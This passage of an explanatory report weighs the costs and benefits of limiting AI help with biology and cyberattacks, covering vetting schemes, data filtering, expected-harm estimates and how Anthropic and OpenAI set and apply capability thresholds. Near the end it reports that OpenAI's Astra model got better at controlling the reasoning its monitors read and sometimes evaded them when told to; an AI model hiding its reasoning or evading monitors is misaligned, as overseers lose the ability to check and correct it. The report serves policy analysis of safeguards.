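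OpenAI offers something similar. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. The program gives vetted institutions a less restricted service, after considering things like their biosafety and security controls. But it is only for select institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI. A large drug company can meet that condition much more easily than a small university laboratory in a poor country, even though the laboratory might have just as good a reason to study a local disease.

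Developers sometimes give access to a very small group first. *What's inside Anthropic Claude Fable, Mythos 5.1* (Nusca, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to give only a handful of partners the most advanced cyber abilities of its Astra model, then admit more once it was confident in the safeguards. This gives the developer time to find problems, but everyone outside the group has to wait, including people who would have used the model well.

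Vetting also can't guarantee good intentions. Bruce Ivins, the suspected anthrax attacker, was a respected biodefence researcher and would probably have qualified for any scheme like this. A developer can reduce the risk by continuing to monitor vetted users and loosening only the safeguards that interfere with their work.

Data filtering works differently, because a model can't repeat details it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed material relevant to biological weapons from a model's training data. The model did worse on questions about dangerous biology, and they detected no loss in unrelated abilities. It also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. This makes filtering especially useful for open-weight models, whose users can remove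 most other safeguards.

Filtering training data never interrupts a programmer's work or blocks a harmless question about a blood test, but an agent with a web browser can still look up some of the missing facts. Filtering could hinder a vetted virologist more than any other limit, because the developer can't switch the missing knowledge back on. The developer would have to train the model further or maintain a second version and protect it from theft.

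## Can a rare catastrophe and everyday benefits be put on one scale?

Limiting AI help with biology may slow hundreds of thousands of scientists a little every week, and it may prevent a pandemic, though one would probably not have happened anyway. Economists and regulators often compare these effects by expected harm, which is probability times damage. But nobody knows the probability of AI-assisted mass murder to within a factor of ten. Some critics also think that no total, however carefully calculated, could justify certain risks.

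### How the calculation works

An expected-harm calculation for a limit takes four numbers:

- the yearly probability of the catastrophe without AI
- how much AI adds to that probability
- the size of the damage
- the share of the added risk that the limit removes

The harm that a limit on AI prevents in an average year equals the yearly probability of catastrophe that AI adds, times the damage a catastrophe would do, times the share of the added probability that the limit removes. The limit is worth having if this harm is greater than the yearly benefit it takes away. Calculating the added probability requires an estimate of the probability without AI, because most of the evidence is a ratio of the probability with AI to the probability without it.

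COVID-19 gives a rough idea of the damage. In October 2020, the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that the pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion, including a money value for lost lives and health. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, later redid the estimate with better data. As Anthropic notes in its February risk report, the new total was still about $16 trillion (range $10 trillion to $22 trillion), but with less economic damage and more harm to mental health.

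Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a pandemic that costs $16 trillion. The expected harm is $16 billion a year. A limit that removes half of the added risk is worth $8 billion a year, as long as attackers can't switch to another model. Suppose also that the limit takes two hours a week from each of 400,000 scientists, 50 weeks a year, and that an hour of their time is worth $75. The cost is $3 billion a year, so the limit is worth having.

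But the 0.1 is an assumption, and the answer changes if it is ten times too high or too low.

| AI's addition to the yearly chance | Expected harm per year | Value of halving it | Worth a cost of $3 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | $1.6 billion | $0.8 billion | No |
| 0.1 percentage points | $16 billion | $8 billion | Yes |
| 1 percentage point | $160 billion | $80 billion | Yes, more than 25 times over |

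The limit breaks even when AI adds about 0.04 percentage points to the annual chance of a pandemic, or one extra pandemic every 2,700 years. Judging whether the real figure is above or below this may be easier than estimating it directly.

The damage is less uncertain than the probability, but it depends on whose losses are counted. The $16 trillion estimate covers only the United States. The International Monetary Fund estimated that the pandemic would reduce world output by $13.8 trillion by 2024, not counting the deaths. If 10 million people died and each life is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use, the deaths alone come to $100 trillion.

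### From test results to a probability

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to estimate the missing probability for one threat model, in which a lone attacker or a very small group starts an epidemic. The report, published by the research group GovAI, multiplies six quantities:

- how many people have a given level of training
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
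- what share of those could also plan the attack and escape the police
- how many of the people who could do all this would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to cause an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths
- how many people would die in such an epidemic

Righetti based the numbers on past attacks, comparisons with other crimes, interviews and surveys. Without AI, about 89,000 people could carry out the attack, and the chance of such an epidemic is 0.15% a year. Righetti then considered a future model that raises the share of science graduates who can do the laboratory work from 1% to 11% and helps them write a satisfactory plan. The number of capable people would rise about elevenfold, to 981,000. The yearly chance would rise only sevenfold, to about 1%, because Righetti assumes the newly capable people are less likely to try than the trained biologists who could already do it.

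The expected number of deaths rises from 2,000 a year to 14,000. At the value the US government places on a life, the extra 12,000 deaths are equivalent to about $100 billion a year. If AI also helped discover new viruses, the total would be about 52,000 deaths a year. These figures assume no added safeguards.

The model is most useful for showing which assumptions matter in combination. If only the laboratory success rate of science graduates rose to 10%, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If one in a million capable graduates also made an attempt each year, expected deaths would exceed 100,000 a year. So a laboratory trial alone can't establish the size of the risk.

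Six experts and five superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) reviewed the estimates. Their median estimate was somewhat lower, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. This support is only partly independent, because they had read Righetti's draft and reasoning before answering.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, directly asked 46 experts and 22 top forecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test.

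Most participants thought that AI wouldn't pass this test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study. The participants may have assumed that an AI with a high score would also be useful in a laboratory, but the 2025 trial with beginners gave little support for that. The o3 result therefore doesn't show that the risk rose fivefold.

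The study is also one of the few attempts to quantify the effect of safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert expected a risk of 1.25%. With protections against tricking the models, and a law requiring DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%. The safeguards would therefore remove about 90% of the added risk. If the average epidemic of this kind did only a tenth of the damage that COVID-19 did in the United States, the safeguards would be worth about $14 billion a year. Much of the effect, however, may come from screening DNA orders rather than from limits on models.

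In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later checked how such forecasts respond to evidence. They asked 77 forecasters and experts about the risk of a similar outbreak before and after the results of the laboratory trial came out. Most had expected AI to help beginners much more than it did, and virologists were the furthest off. Among the 65 who answered both times, the median estimate of that risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

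| Source | Event | Starting estimate | If AI gains a dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Lone attacker causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths | 0.15% a year | 1.0% |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.1% a year | 0.6% |
| Williams and colleagues | People cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, by accident or on purpose | 0.3% in 2028 | 1.25%, or 0.4% with safeguards |
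| Parry and colleagues | People cause an outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, by accident or on purpose | 0.3% in 2028 | 0.7% if a new trial finds that AI makes beginners five times as successful |

The similarity between the estimates is less reassuring because they share some authors, methods and participants. The experts in the 2025 study also gave a slightly higher risk if AI did well on a written test than if half of all non-experts could make influenza virus, even though the latter is far closer to an attack. The difference may be noise, but it suggests that people find it hard to distinguish between very small probabilities.

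### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones studied a much larger gamble, in which AI makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. His reasoning applies equally whether the deaths come from misuse or from an AI system pursuing its own goals.

In his simplest model, each year of using AI raises people's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. He compares the two using the value of a year of life, which is about $250,000 by American estimates, or six times the average person's yearly consumption. One more year of AI therefore brings an expected loss of 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, and a gain of 10%, so people should keep using AI. If the chance of extinction were 2%, the expected loss would be 12% and they should stop at once.

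As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more compared with further consumption. Under the 1% risk, people should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption. How soon this happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called gamma. When your consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to you if gamma is 1, a quarter as much if gamma is 2, and an eighth as much if gamma is 3.

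With a gamma of 1, people should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a gamma of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have taken a 4% chance of extinction.

Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction at the start, after which consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. He also considers an extreme case in which consumption becomes unlimited, and a case in which AI halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200. The table shows the largest risk of extinction that would be worth taking.

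| Gamma | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When gamma is above 1, consumption can only make a life so good, so even unlimited wealth justifies little extra risk. In slides for a later talk, Jones (2025) remarks that people don't need "a 4th flat screen TV". Extra years of life don't lose value in the same way. If you care only about your own survival, it makes no difference whether you die of cancer or because of AI, so a large enough fall in ordinary deaths can outweigh a large risk of extinction.

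On these results, cost-benefit reasoning can support either continuing frontier AI development or halting it. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases could accept a large risk. But in a survey that Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Someone who agrees, has a gamma of 2 or 3 and doesn't expect AI to lengthen lives should want to halt development, even if AI would bring 10% growth.

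The main weakness of these models for setting limits on misuse is that they consider only whether to use AI or not. Someone might accept a 25% risk in exchange for a much longer life, but that doesn't justify taking the risk if a classifier could remove much of the danger and keep the cures. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out spending on safety and the option to wait. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, but many would consider extinction far worse because it also prevents all future generations from existing.

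In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million that US agencies are willing to spend to save a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of average economic output. In most of his scenarios, the United States should spend at least 1% of its output, or close to $300 billion, on reducing the risk every year. For comparison, the country lost nearly 4% of its output while responding to COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

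The least certain input in Jones's paper is how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk. He has no data on this, so he tries a wide range of values. If the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the best amount to spend can be zero. A limit that costs users a few billion dollars a year would be cheap by his standard, but only if it reduced the risk.

### Can guesses support a decision?

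Many people object to multiplying a well-studied cost by a number that someone made up. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the respondents initially put the chance of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. A developer could justify almost any policy by choosing an expert from one end or the other. The result also looks more scientific than it is, because readers can't tell from a figure like "$8 billion a year" that it depends on a guess.

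The best reply is that a developer has to decide anyway. If it releases a model without the limit in the worked example, it is betting that AI adds less than 0.04 percentage points, even if it never wrote that number down. Anthropic judged in February that its work passes a cost-benefit test but published no total, which makes the judgement harder to challenge than a published calculation with a bad number in it. People can also improve their guesses. The respondents disagreed much less after they saw the trial results and each other's forecasts.

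If the answer depends mainly on one unknown number, it also makes sense to pay for research on it. A larger laboratory trial might cost tens of millions of dollars, but in the example a wrong decision costs billions every year.

### When the worst cases dominate the sum

Very large disasters can outweigh everything else in an expected-harm calculation. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year, close to the 12,000 extra deaths in Righetti's main scenario. But nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance for something that has never happened.

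The same problem affects less extreme estimates. Righetti's estimate of 14,000 deaths a year is the middle of a range from about 1,200 to 305,000. If the range has the lopsided shape that statisticians call lognormal, the average is close to 60,000. An expected-harm calculation should use the average, so the usual practice of reporting the middle estimate may understate the expected harm by a factor of four. But about two-thirds of that average comes from the worst tenth of cases, which Righetti knows least about.

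It is better to give the total both with and without the worst cases than to ignore them, because they are the reason for worrying about pandemics at all. Righetti did this for the size of an epidemic, using several studies of past outbreaks and a survey. Most of these sources implied an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, or 0.4 million to 1.1 million without epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. If a limit is worth having even on the lower figures, nobody needs to settle the argument about extreme events. The benefits can also be extreme, since an AI model might help to stop a natural pandemic that would otherwise kill 100 million people.

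### Who bears the risk?

AI companies and their customers receive many of the benefits of AI, but a pandemic that an AI model helped to cause would kill people everywhere. A farmer who has never used an AI model could be one of them. Standard cost-benefit analysis approves a policy if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers, even if they never do, but people who die in a pandemic can't be compensated.

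Everyone exposed to a risk can't have a veto over it, because then no country could allow cars or power stations. Societies accept such risks when the people exposed to them share in the benefits and have some say in the rules. Neither condition clearly holds for AI. Supporters of a limit could reasonably ask for foreign deaths to count as much as domestic ones, for developers to pay for harm they contribute to, and for someone other than the developer to choose the acceptable level of risk.

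The argument also depends on who benefits. In Jones's models, poor people should accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them. That supports fewer limits on AI only if the growth reaches the poor.

### Delay and irreversible harm

A developer can loosen a strict limit within weeks, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology safeguards, but nobody can undo a pandemic, so caution has a value that a simple calculation leaves out. If better evidence or a better classifier will probably arrive within a year, a developer can keep a strict limit until then and decide whether to loosen it. Tom Houlden (2024) added the option of a pause to Jones's model, and corrected code from August 2025 shows that pausing can be the best choice under some assumptions.

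But delay also causes irreversible harm, because people who die while waiting for a drug can't benefit from it later. Suppose a limit removes half of the added risk in Righetti's main scenario, which would avert 6,000 expected deaths a year. If the limit also caused a one-year delay in a treatment that would save 10,000 people a year, it would lead to more expected deaths than it prevented. The patients would be real people with a known disease, while the attack would probably never happen. Expected harm still gives patients and potential attack victims the same weight, which seems right, since a death is just as bad when nobody could have predicted who would die.

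The argument about cures is strongest against limits that block almost all biology for everyone. It is weaker against a narrow limit with exceptions for vetted scientists, because only the delay caused by the limit counts. If AI would shorten a ten-year drug project by three years without the limit, and by one month less with it, the limit delays the drug by only one month.

### Precaution and tolerable risk

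The precautionary principle is one of several rules that avoid adding up all the benefits and harms. In its moderate form, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This would support a cheap classifier that screens for biological weapons misuse, even though nobody has proved that AI helps terrorists. In its strict form, a developer would have to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Many people who want to stop frontier development reason this way.

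The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strict precautionary principle forbids every option, because every option carries some risk. Banning a model that might help to make a virus could delay a vaccine. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has tried to rescue the principle by narrowing it. He would guard against the worst outcome only when nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care little about gains beyond what the cautious choice gives them. Catastrophic misuse arguably meets the first two conditions. It may meet the third when the extra gain is slightly better spreadsheets for a company, but not when it is a cancer drug that a patient is waiting for.

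Engineers more often use a tolerable-risk rule, which limits a product's risk however useful the product is. In aviation, each failure that could destroy an airliner must have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight. Regulators based this figure on past serious accidents, which had happened about once every million hours. Roughly a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. To keep new designs from doing worse, regulators allowed one such accident every 10 million hours and divided that allowance equally among an assumed 100 possible failures.

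Even the nuclear industry, which has a reputation for extreme caution, accepts some risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of a one-in-10,000 chance per year of serious damage to a reactor's core. If each of the world's 400 or so reactors only just met it, one would suffer such damage about every 25 years.

Limits published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive are easier to compare with the estimates for AI. The regulator considers an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its chance is above one in 5,000 a year. Righetti's 1% chance of an epidemic is 50 times as high, and the epidemic would kill at least 200 times as many people. But the regulator also considers an individual's yearly risk of death broadly acceptable if it is one in a million. Spread over the world's population, 14,000 deaths a year is a risk of less than two in a million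 per person. The danger therefore looks intolerable as a single event but almost negligible as a risk to each person. The accident limit also applies to one industrial site, not a technology used worldwide, and even Righetti's estimate without AI exceeds it.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to set shared limits for AI based on expected harm. For cyberattacks, they multiplied the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the damage per success, and added up the results for ten kinds of attack. They estimated that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it through a public service. They used $1 billion, the property-damage threshold in California's SB 53, as a reference point. A developer would have to cut the harm to about 1.5% of what public access would cause to stay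 below that threshold.

The dollar figures are fragile because many of the inputs are the authors' own judgements and the total leaves out everything AI does for defenders. About 73% of the harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, in which criminals trick people by email. If defenders' AI cancelled all of that, about $18 billion would remain, still far above the $1 billion reference point in California's law. But that threshold applies to a single incident, while the estimate adds up a year of mostly small crimes. The comparison also leaves out the benefits, so it would treat a model that adds $2 billion to the economy the same as one that adds $500 billion.

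Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards, regardless of these sums, once a model's success rate at completing a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network is clearly above zero. No model had completed the attack before 2026. GPT-5.5 then did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

They couldn't set an equivalent limit for biological weapons because no single existing test covers the whole route to an attack, still has room to measure improvement, and has support from several companies. Aviation regulators could start from a long record of accidents, and security researchers can compare their estimates with real break-ins. Sophisticated biological attacks have almost no record, so even a careful estimate remains a structured expert judgement that nobody can check against events.

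## How do developers decide where to limit a model?

The largest AI developers don't publish calculations like these when they limit a model. They describe in advance the abilities that would make a model dangerous, test for those abilities, and strengthen safeguards if the model has them. A few executives then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Two such decisions in 2026 were especially difficult. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 fell just short of its threshold for novel weapons, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after deciding that it had crossed the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks.

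### From threat model to release

For each threat model on its main list, OpenAI writes down what a model would have to be able to do to make severe harm meaningfully more likely. It then tests the model with the best tools available, using a version that almost never refuses, because an attacker might get past the refusals. It treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since people often learn to get more out of a model after its release.

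OpenAI runs automated tests first, and chooses beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, which can ask for slower work such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. The group makes an overall judgement, so a high score alone doesn't determine whether the model has reached the threshold.

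If the group thinks the model has crossed a threshold, staff list the plausible ways someone could use it to cause the harm and match safeguards to each. They can argue that users won't be able to get the dangerous help, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, or that the people with access won't misuse the model. They might rely on the third argument for a vaccine laboratory, but they would need one of the first two for a public chatbot. The group then judges the remaining risk and can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or propose different terms.

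OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision. That person also appoints the advisory group's members and can decide without waiting for their advice. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Anthropic also tests each new model, and every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its models and safeguards as a whole. According to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its specialists draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide whether development and release can go ahead. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can appoint board members, what they decided. The board and the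 trust must also approve the decision only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already pose.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches a dangerous level. Staff then write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards make release acceptable. One of Google's governance bodies must find it adequate before a general release, but the framework doesn't name a single official who must approve the safety case.

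### What the thresholds say

OpenAI calls its two levels High and Critical, and Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The table lists those most relevant to misuse.

| Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | "Significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages", and to use them |
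| Anthropic, CB-2 | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons with catastrophic potential |
| OpenAI, High (biological and chemical) | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats |
| OpenAI, Critical (biological and chemical) | Enable an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or, when connected to equipment, make a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention |
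| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Remove bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working exploits of every severity level with no human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal |
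| Google DeepMind, weapons uplift | Help attackers with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause additional expected harm on that scale |

Anthropic and OpenAI base their lower biological thresholds on almost the same person, someone with some technical training but no special expertise. Their upper thresholds differ more. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to develop something new, while Anthropic's CB-2 requires a model to stand in for a world-leading specialist on a team that already has millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from top universities. A model that made experts much more capable without replacing any of them might therefore count as Critical but fall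 short of CB-2.

None of these thresholds is defined as a test score. Google DeepMind's wording is closest to the calculations in the previous section because it refers to expected harm. Nobody can observe expected harm in a test, so the company's staff have to infer it from what a model does in artificial tasks.

All three companies also have thresholds for AI systems that speed up AI research. These matter for misuse mainly because faster research could bring the other dangers sooner.

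### What follows from crossing a threshold

At OpenAI, a model that reaches the High threshold needs stronger security during development and safeguards against misuse before release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to sell it. The company promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified which safeguards would be sufficient.

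For CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve a set of protections it calls ASL-3, which includes classifiers, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and measures against theft of the model. It also thinks every developer should be able to make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to keep meeting that standard itself but doesn't guarantee it.

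For CB-2, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong, applied to a wider range of requests, and says it will advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying routes to a weapon. It recommends much stronger protections for the industry as a whole, so that even well-funded teams would be unlikely to trick the model reliably or to cause a catastrophe by stealing it. That would probably require security close to the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, a level meant to withstand most operations by the most capable states. Anthropic doesn't say it expects to meet this standard.

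Reducing the risk from capable weapons teams to a very low level might mean withholding useful help from many honest life scientists, because such a team's requests would look much like those of a company developing a vaccine. Vetting reduces this problem, but a state weapons programme may be able to work through a respectable laboratory.

### Why Anthropic dropped its fixed commitments

Anthropic's policy used to rest on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, the company would not train or release it without safeguards that met a standard set in advance. The company wanted to make the hard decision before it had a finished model and a release date. Outsiders could also check whether it had kept its word.

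Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, replaced most of this. Anthropic said it made the change because one developer's pause might not make the world safer if less careful rivals carried on, and because it had found lists of controls for future models too rigid. It now publishes nonbinding safety goals, which it calls ambitious but achievable, and grades its own progress toward them. Its remaining promises to delay a model depend largely on what competitors do, although it says it may pause in other circumstances too.

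Each Risk Report must now contain a "risk-benefit determination", which replaces the old rule and explains whether and why the benefits justify the risks. This has advantages, because a fixed rule might hold back a harmless model after a badly designed test, or let a dangerous one through because nobody had foreseen the danger. But a written judgement is also much harder to fail, because a critic who could once ask whether the promised safeguards were in place now has to show that Anthropic weighed dozens of considerations wrongly, often without seeing the evidence.

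In its February report, Anthropic judged the risk from each of its main threat models to be low, and said that its development and release of AI so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test". The benefits it discussed came from having Anthropic at the frontier, and included the chance to prioritise especially beneficial uses of AI, make safer practices practical for the industry, and inform the world about AI.

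This way of counting benefits makes the test easy to pass. If each new model helps keep Anthropic at the frontier, the company can credit each one with everything it does there, including its safety research and its advice to governments. A stricter test would count only what would be lost if Anthropic released a particular model three months later or with tighter limits, which in many cases would be far less. Anthropic could fairly answer that it is hard to say how much of its influence depends on any one model, and that a company that always waited might eventually have little influence left. But that argument is about long-term strategy and gives little help in deciding how strict a biology classifier should be.

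In August, Anthropic raised some of its risk ratings and again concluded that its models pass the test. According to a news report carried by Webull, the company acknowledged that the balance could shift as its systems become more capable.

### Was Mythos 5 a CB-2 model?

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, which was the easier judgement. The model did far better than the average expert on written virology questions, and older models had already greatly improved people's plans in trials. No laboratory trial has shown that a beginner could carry out such a plan with Mythos 5, but treating it as over the threshold was the cautious choice, and the safeguards for that level already existed.

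CB-2 was much less clear. Anthropic thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still placed the model below the threshold, mainly because its exercises had shown weaknesses in the model's judgement and original thinking.

The wording of the CB-2 threshold made a difference. Anthropic changed it on 26 May 2026, two weeks before releasing Mythos 5. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old version covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may give such attackers significant uplift but concluded that the models don't meet the new definition.

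Suppose a well-funded team has everything it needs except a world-class specialist. A model halves the team's design time and catches half of the mistakes the specialist would have caught. That is surely significant help, but the team still needs the specialist, so the model would have crossed the old threshold but falls short of the new one. Mythos 5 seems to be in a similar position.

Anthropic (2026) said that it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". There is a good case for the change, because "significantly help" is so vague that a well-stocked library might qualify, while the lack of a few rare experts is a specific obstacle. Removing that obstacle could cause the kind of sudden jump in danger that a threshold should catch. However, a model could also increase the danger without replacing a specialist, for example by letting existing specialists work for several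 groups at once. Mowshowitz considers substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one.

The change probably had little effect on the public version of the model. Fable 5 went on sale with almost all of biology blocked, close to the wider coverage Anthropic promises at CB-2, although the company narrowed the restrictions in August. The change mainly spared Anthropic an awkward disclosure. When a model crosses a threshold, Anthropic is supposed to discuss in its next Risk Report whether it meets the standard it recommends for the whole industry. For CB-2, that standard includes protection against theft by very capable attackers.

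Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence and points out that this conclusion depends heavily on exercises with human participants. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of was the RNA design task, which Anthropic introduced in May. Exercises with people are more realistic than automated tests, but a handful of teams is too few to settle a close case.

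### How OpenAI released a Critical model

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached this view only the night before, after several days of tests.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face breach in July | Paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
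| 7 August | Said it couldn't rule out Critical ability, and paused work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run and many other Astra tasks were still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

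Once OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had Critical ability, it isolated the model's test environments, restricted its access to networks and tools, improved protection against theft, and monitored all of its work as an agent. Staff are supposed to stop the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it was checking.

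Several kinds of test provided evidence of Critical ability. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers might have been in the training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious browser flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes expert-led assessments in which Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

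OpenAI then had to decide whether its safeguards were strong enough. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If refusals were the only protection, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would still have about an 83% chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers, investigates suspicious accounts, and makes the model refuse more kinds of request from users it considers high-risk.

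OpenAI also limited who could use Astra's most dangerous skills. At launch, the public could use Astra for defensive work such as reviewing code, but not for creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and members of OpenAI's trusted access scheme were to get the same access later. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

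Some of the remaining risk concerned the monitoring itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that the monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra appeared less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break its rules. A week after the release, the company added that the lack of observed failures doesn't prove the model is reliable in every setting.

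The release came less than four weeks after OpenAI's first warning. Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development is debatable. It stopped some work on Astra and continued other work under tighter controls, which would be consistent with the promise if those controls amount to a Critical standard. But OpenAI announced only particular measures, not a general standard that outsiders could check them against. It had also said in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but on 18 August it still described that update as planned.

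### Do thresholds move when models approach them?

Critics say a threshold isn't much of a limit if the company can rewrite it whenever a model comes close. They can point to Anthropic, which in 2026 changed CB-2 and reworded its threshold for automated AI research twice, in April and July.

Mowshowitz says he takes these documents seriously but no longer literally. He expects a developer to change a line or find a way around it if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the line even if it hasn't. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good decisions so far about what to release, but he would like companies to honour a threshold even when they think the result is silly, because people under pressure to release a product are good at finding reasons why a rule shouldn't apply.

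He accepts that companies must sometimes be able to loosen their rules, since otherwise they would never adopt strict ones. Companies also wrote these first thresholds before anyone had seen the abilities they describe, so some will turn out to be badly worded. A company that changes a threshold could reduce suspicion by judging its next model under both the old and new wording and publishing both results. If the model crossed only the old threshold, everyone could see what difference the change made.

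OpenAI's decision on Astra is a partial counterexample, because the company used the definition of Critical that it had published in April 2025 and declared that the model met it, but still released the model. At both companies, crossing a threshold leads to more safeguards and more explanation, and it rules out a release only if the company's leaders decide that the safeguards aren't good enough.

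That makes the standard for safeguards at least as important as the threshold. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch objects that OpenAI's standard, to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, gives almost no information because it would be the right standard for any dangerous ability. OpenAI lists examples of safeguards and ways to measure them, such as how much effort red-teamers need to get past them, but it doesn't say how much effort is enough.

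### What happens when the tests run out?

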